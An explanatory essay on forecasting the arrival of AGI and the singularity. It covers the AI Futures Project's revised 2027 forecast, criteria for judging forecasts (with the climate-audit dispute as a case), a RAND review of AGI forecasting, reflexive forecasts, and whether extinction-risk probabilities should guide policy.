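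One estimate based on METR's figures is that AI has sped up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. It assumes that the rate of progress has doubled and that AI is responsible for 80% of the change on a logarithmic scale, which gives 2^0.8, or 1.74. The result varies widely across the range of values that METR and its critics consider plausible.

| Overall acceleration | Speed-up if AI's share is 80% | Speed-up if AI's share is 50% |
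|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.23 | 1.14 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.31 | 1.18 |
| 2 (METR's central estimate) | 1.74 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 1.73 |

A speed-up of 1.7 would put the world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario on this measure. It would also be a serious failure for the AI Futures Model. In forecasts the group had published less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave less than a 4% chance that the speed-up would be 1.7 or more in November.

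Lifland and colleagues then estimated a new date in several ways.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff's own reports of how much AI helps | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
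| Keep only the AI Futures Model's simulations with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The dates agree fairly well, but the methods share much of their evidence. Several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself, so an error in either source would shift several dates together.

The February date also depends on a small, extreme subset of the simulations, since fewer than 4% match what happened even in Kokotajlo's version. Selecting the matching simulations is a legitimate way to update a model if the model is roughly right, but this one has just failed. When Lifland and colleagues also required the selected simulations to have a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the date moved later.

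### Learning, or a model too loose to matter?

The AI Futures Model gave the inferred speed-up less than a 4% chance, and the group behind it published that figure even though it counts against the model. A model flexible enough to fit any outcome would not have given such a low probability. This is evidence against the suspicion that the group's models can produce any date its members want, which arises because the group moved its date from 2027 to about 2030 and back within 19 months. The same outcome would give at least ten times as much support to a forecast that had put its chance at 40%.

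The group also revised its dates in both directions. A forecaster whose revisions always go the same way is probably responding too slowly to evidence. The group moved its dates later when it decided that partial automation would help research less, and earlier when METR found that automation seemed to be helping more. These revisions concerned the same explicit assumption in the model, which is good evidence that the group was learning.

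Others were surprised too. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. Zvi was less impressed by the surprise because Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5 about six weeks before METR's report, so the group could have started adjusting then.

The evidence for abandoning the old date is stronger than the evidence for the new one. Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why their model had failed. They published quickly because they considered the matter urgent, and warned that the modeling might contain errors. The fact that AI is speeding up research more than expected is a reason to expect a superhuman AI researcher sooner, but they can't say with much confidence how much sooner without knowing which part of the model was wrong. Their 2027 forecast is therefore mostly an informed judgment supported by simple extrapolations.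 If the speed-up is actually 1.3, the forecast should move later again.

The forecast will also be hard to score. Lifland and colleagues say a superhuman AI researcher exists roughly when a company would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers with no AI. No company is likely to face that choice, so someone will have to judge, probably from internal data, what it would have chosen. The forecast also applies only if developers don't substantially slow down. The same post calls for an industry-wide pause, and if that happens, nobody will be able to tell whether 2027 was right.

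## Criteria for telling a researched forecast from an opinion

A researched forecast differs from an opinion in how much of it other people can check, though a forecast that nobody can check may still come true. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is mostly judgment, but outsiders can examine the models behind it and see where they failed, which they can't do with a year someone names in an interview.

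### Eight criteria

A forecast is closer to research the more of these conditions it meets:

1. The forecaster defines the event and gives a date, a probability or both. Otherwise nobody can say whether the forecast failed.
2. Another person could rerun the method. If two people follow the same steps and get very different dates, the original date came from something the forecaster didn't write down.
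3. The data and assumptions are public, so readers can replace an assumption they doubt and see how far the date moves.
4. The forecaster has tested the method on past data at a similar range. A method that works six months ahead may fail at twenty years.
5. The forecaster compares the method with a baseline, such as "no change" or "the trend continues". Without one, a good score may only mean that the question was easy.
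6. The forecaster states the uncertainty and shows which assumptions the answer depends on most.
7. The forecaster keeps a public record of misses and revisions, because people tend to remember the hits.
8. The forecaster doesn't gain from a particular answer, since a stake is a reason to pick convenient assumptions wherever the evidence leaves a choice.

Most of these criteria come from research on forecasting methods. J. Scott Armstrong of the Wharton School (not Stuart Armstrong, who studied predictions of when AI would arrive) produced a handbook in 2001 with 40 experts and 123 reviewers, and its advice grew into a checklist of 140 principles. The principles include open data, full disclosure of methods, tests on data not used to build the model, and a description of the forecasters' possible biases. Green and Armstrong (2007) report in *Global Warming* that strong empirical evidence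 supports 31 of the 140. Some of the others rest on common sense or received wisdom. The requirement to define the predicted event precisely comes more from forecasting tournaments, whose organizers can't score a vague claim.

A forecast that meets the criteria is easier to correct, but not necessarily more accurate. Mullins graded hundreds of old long-range forecasts and found no combination of method, subject, horizon and origin that predicted which ones would succeed.

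### An audit that went wrong

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong used the 140 principles to audit the climate forecasts of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science. They had asked 240 experts for the most credible long-term forecast of global temperature, and 30 of the 42 who named a credible source named the IPCC's latest report. Each man read the report's chapter on climate models, then spent about an hour rating it against the principles, from −2 for failing to follow a principle to +2 for following it.

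Green and Armstrong judged 127 forecasting principles relevant to the IPCC chapter and found enough information to rate it on 89. By their rating, it violated 72 of those, 60 of them clearly. They concluded that its forecasts were "the opinions of scientists transformed by mathematics and obscured by complex writing". In their view, a prediction of warming deserved no more credence than a prediction of cooling, and the best available forecast was "no change".

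Their average ratings, −1.37 and −1.35, were almost identical. This agreement is weak evidence of objectivity, because both men had helped develop the rating software and could easily have shared the same misunderstandings. They published their ratings and invited others to repeat the audit, but nobody had done so by the time the paper appeared.

The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt (2007), in *Green and Armstrong's scientific forecast*, replied that Green and Armstrong had ignored physically based modeling. They had recommended a kind of test that hides part of the temperature record and checks whether the model can predict it. This suits a purely statistical model, which learns from that record. But climate models don't derive their projections from the history of temperature changes, and modelers test them in other ways. For example, modelers had used them to simulate the last ice age and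 had forecast the effects of the eruption of Mount Pinatubo before observing them. Schmidt added that the IPCC's projections had already been more accurate than a forecast of "no change".

Schmidt also parodied the method by rating Green and Armstrong on six principles of his own and announcing a "scientific" score of −1.66, though his six ratings average −1.33. His point was that attaching numbers to subjective ratings doesn't make them objective. Scientists made the same complaint about a similar audit of polar bear forecasts that Armstrong and Green took part in. In their *Rebuttal of "Polar bear population forecasts"* (2009), Amstrup, Caswell and colleagues called the principles too ambiguous and subjective to audit science reliably.

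Temperatures have since settled much of the argument. *Evaluating the performance of past climate model projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared old projections with observations. According to NASA, 10 of the 17 projections, made between 1970 and 2007, closely matched observations, and the number rose to 14 once the researchers corrected for differences between the assumed and actual levels of carbon dioxide and other influences on climate. The first count measures how good the projections were as forecasts, while the second measures how well the models turned emissions into temperatures, which is what the physics was supposed to do. Schmidt co-wrote the study, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

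*Evidence-Based Forecasting for Climate Change* cites a 2011 study in which six simple extrapolations predicted temperatures over the 20 years to 2007 better than the IPCC's "business as usual" projections did. That is a fair criticism of those projections, and a trend line is a harder baseline to beat than "no change". But the extrapolations trended upward on average, so they don't support the idea that cooling was as likely as warming.

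An auditor needs to understand the subject as well as the checklist. Green and Armstrong were right to look for tests on unseen data and comparisons with a baseline, but they went wrong because they looked in one chapter and didn't know the field well enough to recognize the tests that modelers had run.

The climate forecasts held up because modelers could rely on physical laws that other scientists had tested for centuries. Forecasts of the singularity have no equivalent. A model of an intelligence explosion depends on how quickly research gets harder and how much extra effort helps, and nobody has measured either well. "Opinions transformed by mathematics" is therefore a reasonable description of many models that produce a date for the singularity, though it was unfair to climate models.

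### RAND's review

Sarma and colleagues reviewed the field of AGI forecasting for the research organization RAND in 2026. Their main complaint was the lack of independent checking. A single team or individual usually builds each influential model, and other researchers haven't systematically tried to reproduce the results, find coding errors or test different assumptions. Competing research groups do this routinely in weather forecasting and macroeconomics. The critique of *AI 2027* by the physicist and blogger titotal shows how much such checking can find, but it depended on one person's initiative.

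Another concern is who funds or produces the evidence behind a forecast. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark that many forecasters use to track AI progress, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Mathematicians who wrote problems for it learned of this only when OpenAI announced a new model's score. Meta entered a specially tuned version of a model on a public leaderboard, and it differed substantially from the version the company released. Even an independent forecaster who extrapolates benchmark scores inherits any bias in them, though neither episode shows that AI progress is an illusion.

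The review has an independence problem of its own, because language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic drafted most of the text and so helped to assess forecasts about the companies that made them. Sarma and colleagues disclosed this and reported that the drafts had contained wrong dates and references to nonexistent papers. They saw no sign that the models' errors were biased in one direction, and they said that every coauthor had checked every reference.

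The review still contains some mistakes. It gives two incompatible definitions of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), one of them taken from an older poll that used an easier milestone. It also misreads the survey question about full automation of labor and repeats Armstrong and Sotala's mistaken comparison of experts with non-experts. People make such mistakes without AI too, and independent checking would be worthwhile even without these examples. Anyone who takes a number from the review should check it against its source.

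One of its conclusions also seems too strong. Sarma and colleagues treat the general shift toward earlier AGI dates as a robust signal because it appears in surveys, prediction markets and models, which they call independent methods. These methods are only partly independent, because researchers, traders and modelers all reacted to the same AI systems and many of them read one another's forecasts. Elsewhere in the review, Sarma and colleagues warn that shared social networks and incentives can produce correlated errors.

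### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about AI can affect the outcome it predicts, unlike a forecast of an eclipse. Sarma and colleagues call this effect reflexivity. A forecast that AGI is near can attract money and talented researchers, which may bring AGI closer. It can also frighten governments into regulating AI, which may delay AGI.

Moore's law is the best-known example of a forecast that helped to fulfill itself, because chipmakers treated it partly as a target. Gordon Moore said in 1996 that companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep to the curve. The pressure may be stronger for AI. Vinge argued in 1993 that people would do anything to build superintelligent machines first because the advantage would be so great. Fisher and Severini similarly argue that the belief that AI will transform society creates pressure to get there first. Someone who doubts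 a rival's forecast may still invest in case the rival is right.

Companies' enormous spending on AI shows that they take AGI seriously, and it is more convincing than what they say in interviews because they could lose the money. But if a company invests because it fears its competitors' forecasts are right, its spending isn't independent support for those forecasts. Some of the same companies also publish the earliest dates for AGI.

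A forecast can sometimes be accurate even when publishing it changes the outcome, an effect called reflexivity. Suppose an AI milestone would have a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if nobody forecast it, and every 10 points of published probability leads to enough regulation to cut that chance by 3 points. A forecaster who publishes 60% reduces the true chance to 42%. A forecaster who anticipates the reaction can publish 46%, which reduces the true chance to about 46%.

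Sometimes no single published probability can be accurate, because publishing it changes the true chance. For example, the government might ban the research if the published chance exceeded 50%, and a ban might cut the true chance from 60% to 10%. Any forecast above 50% would then be too high, and any other forecast would be too low. The forecaster can still say something accurate by giving one probability if there is a ban and another if there isn't.

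Reflexivity also makes forecasts harder to grade, because a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster will look like a failed prediction. But this is also an easy excuse for a wrong forecast, so forecasters who use it should have to show that people listened. For example, birth rates fell after the 1960 population forecast, but largely because people became richer, so the fall doesn't make the forecast a successful warning.

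### Five claims

The table applies the eight criteria to five forecasts: von Foerster and colleagues' date for infinite population, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, AI Impacts' latest survey of AI researchers, the AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026, and Elon Musk's remark in January that AGI would arrive by the end of the year.

| Criterion | Population date (1960) | Kurzweil's 2045 | Researcher survey | AI Futures | Musk's remark |
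|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined event with a date or probability | Yes | Date, but a loosely defined event | Yes, though HLMI is hard to confirm | Yes, but hard to score | Date only |
| Method others could rerun | Yes | Mostly | Yes, for collecting opinions | Partly | No |
| Open data and assumptions | Yes | Mostly | Not the respondents' reasons | Partly, as some key data are secret | No |
| Tests on past data at a similar range | Partly | No | No | Model failed within three months | No |
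| Comparison with a baseline | No | No | No | Partly | No |
| Uncertainty and sensitivity | Only for the fit of the curve | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Record of misses and revisions | Kept by others | Yes, but self-graded | Revisions, but no scores | Yes | Kept by others |
| Independence | No obvious stake | Sells books on the subject and has worked for Google | Respondents work in AI | Not an AI company, but wants a pause | Runs an AI company |

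Reasonable people could fill in some of these cells differently. Adding the cells into a score would be a mistake because the criteria aren't equally important. If the predicted event is vaguely defined, most of the other checks are impossible, whereas a forecaster with a financial interest can compensate for it by publishing a method that outsiders can test.

The population forecast does well on the procedural criteria but was badly wrong. Comparing it with a baseline would eventually have exposed the error. Constant growth of 1.5% a year, the formula's own rate for 1960, would have produced a population of about 7 billion by 2020, far closer to the actual 7.8 billion than the formula's 26.6 billion. In 1994, however, the formula was almost exactly right and still more accurate than the baseline. A reader who applied all eight criteria that year would have had good reason to trust it, unless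 they also looked at birth rates and saw that the mechanism behind the forecast had already failed.

Kurzweil's date for the singularity, 2045, is the hardest to classify. It is more than an opinion, because his calculation is explicit enough for others to reconstruct and find the step that matters most, the claim that computing will double about every five months. But he attaches no probability to the date, and he sometimes writes as if none were needed. Fisher and Severini note that he has called the singularity our "destiny" and traced his law of accelerating returns back to the beginning of the universe. They also describe an earlier law of acceleration, which the historian Henry Adams based on the growth of coal extraction. In 1909 Adams predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

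The survey is careful research into what AI researchers think, but the dates they give are opinions. A headline such as "researchers predict 2042" wrongly suggests that the researchers calculated the date.

The AI Futures Project has done more than the others to expose its own mistakes, although its new date depends partly on data that Anthropic won't release. Its forecast is researched in the sense that outsiders can learn from its failure, but that doesn't justify confidence in 2027.

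Musk's remark may contain inside information, but listeners can't separate it from optimism or salesmanship. If AGI arrived this month, he would deserve credit for the date, but we still wouldn't know whether to trust his next prediction. An executive could turn such a remark into a researched forecast by defining AGI, giving a probability and publishing the evidence.

### Should such numbers guide policy?

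In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say they think governments should disregard estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They worry that governments may use these estimates to restrict what people can do, and they argue that a democratic government must be able to justify restrictions to people who disagree. They don't object to people making such estimates in academic work or for private decisions.

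They describe three ways a forecaster could persuade a skeptic:

- The forecaster can point to a reference class, a set of similar past cases. Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough.
- The forecaster can use a tested theory. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilization, but scientists can estimate the risk because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. AI risk depends on technological progress and politics, for which no comparable theory exists.
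- The forecaster can point to a record of accurate predictions. But someone who is good at predicting elections has shown no skill at predicting extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a probability without any of these is only a guess. The guesses in the 2022 existential risk tournament varied widely. The median estimate of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave a number too low to distinguish from zero on the organizers' graph.

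Narayanan and Kapoor also argue mathematically that scores can't be used to identify who exaggerates tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster always states the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. They forecast separate sets of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The second forecaster is wrong only about the 1% of events below that floor, and only slightly. Their average log scores therefore differ by only about 0.01², far less than individual scores vary by luck. Detecting the difference reliably would take on the order of 1/0.01⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million, and about a trillion with the Brier score.

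Ordinary track records can't show whether forecasters exaggerate very small probabilities, but a test using only rare events could. If someone gives each of 300 independent events a 1% chance, and those forecasts are accurate, there is about a 5% chance that none of the events happens. A few hundred suitable questions could therefore expose a forecaster who says 1% when the true probability is one in a million. The test still wouldn't show how well the person estimates extinction risk, so the lack of similar cases is the stronger objection.

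Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring encourages forecasters to give high numbers, since a log score heavily penalizes a forecast of 0% for an event that happens. But forecasters can expect the best result under a proper score by stating the weighted average of the probabilities they consider possible, and a small chance of a large risk should raise that average. Someone who is 90% sure the risk is one in a million and 10% sure it is 10% should say about 1%. That figure isn't exaggerated, but it hides the fact that the forecaster is weighing two very different estimates.

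Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies less strongly to forecasts of AGI dates than to forecasts of extinction. They accept forecasts of milestones such as benchmark results and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. But they warn that a precise milestone may not capture much of what people care about. Forecasters on Metaculus gave a 96% chance that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined this by performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the estimate but thought it meant little for policy. All three of their objections apply almost unchanged to forecasts of the singularity itself.

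The usual reply is that a government can't avoid making an estimate. Suppose a policy would cost $10 billion and would certainly prevent a $10 trillion disaster. If costs and benefits are all that matter, the policy is worthwhile when the chance of the disaster is above 0.1%. A government that rejects it on those grounds is acting as if the chance were lower, even if no official has said so. Publishing the estimate at least lets others challenge it.

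Narayanan and Kapoor also make implicit estimates. They call for policies that would help even if the risk is negligible, and they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. A reader commenting on their essay questioned how they could be confident that restrictions would increase the risk if forecasts are so unreliable, and asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

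Giving a number doesn't guarantee clear communication, but it can reveal a disagreement that words alone might hide. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of an AI catastrophe at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor thought an optimist's figure should be about a thousand times lower. If she had said only that she was optimistic, they might have thought she agreed with them.

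The reply shows that every policy involves a judgment about probability, but not that the published probabilities are any good. Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that such probabilities are meaningless. They say they largely agree with Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends giving probabilities to one-off events. The disagreement is over how far to rely on a poorly supported number, and that depends on the decision. Supporters of a policy need to be better able to defend their number when the policy costs more. In the example above, the policy is worthwhile at either 0.38% or 3%, so officials needn't decide which estimate is right. If it cost $100 billion, the threshold would be 1%, and the policy would be worthwhile at 3% but not at 0.38%.

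Governments can also prepare without settling on a date. Sarma and colleagues suggest choosing in advance which observations would change a government's plans, such as AI automating more than half of AI research. Officials would then respond to something they can measure, but they would still need to estimate how much time they would have to act afterwards. Sarma and colleagues accept that on the shortest timelines there might be very little.
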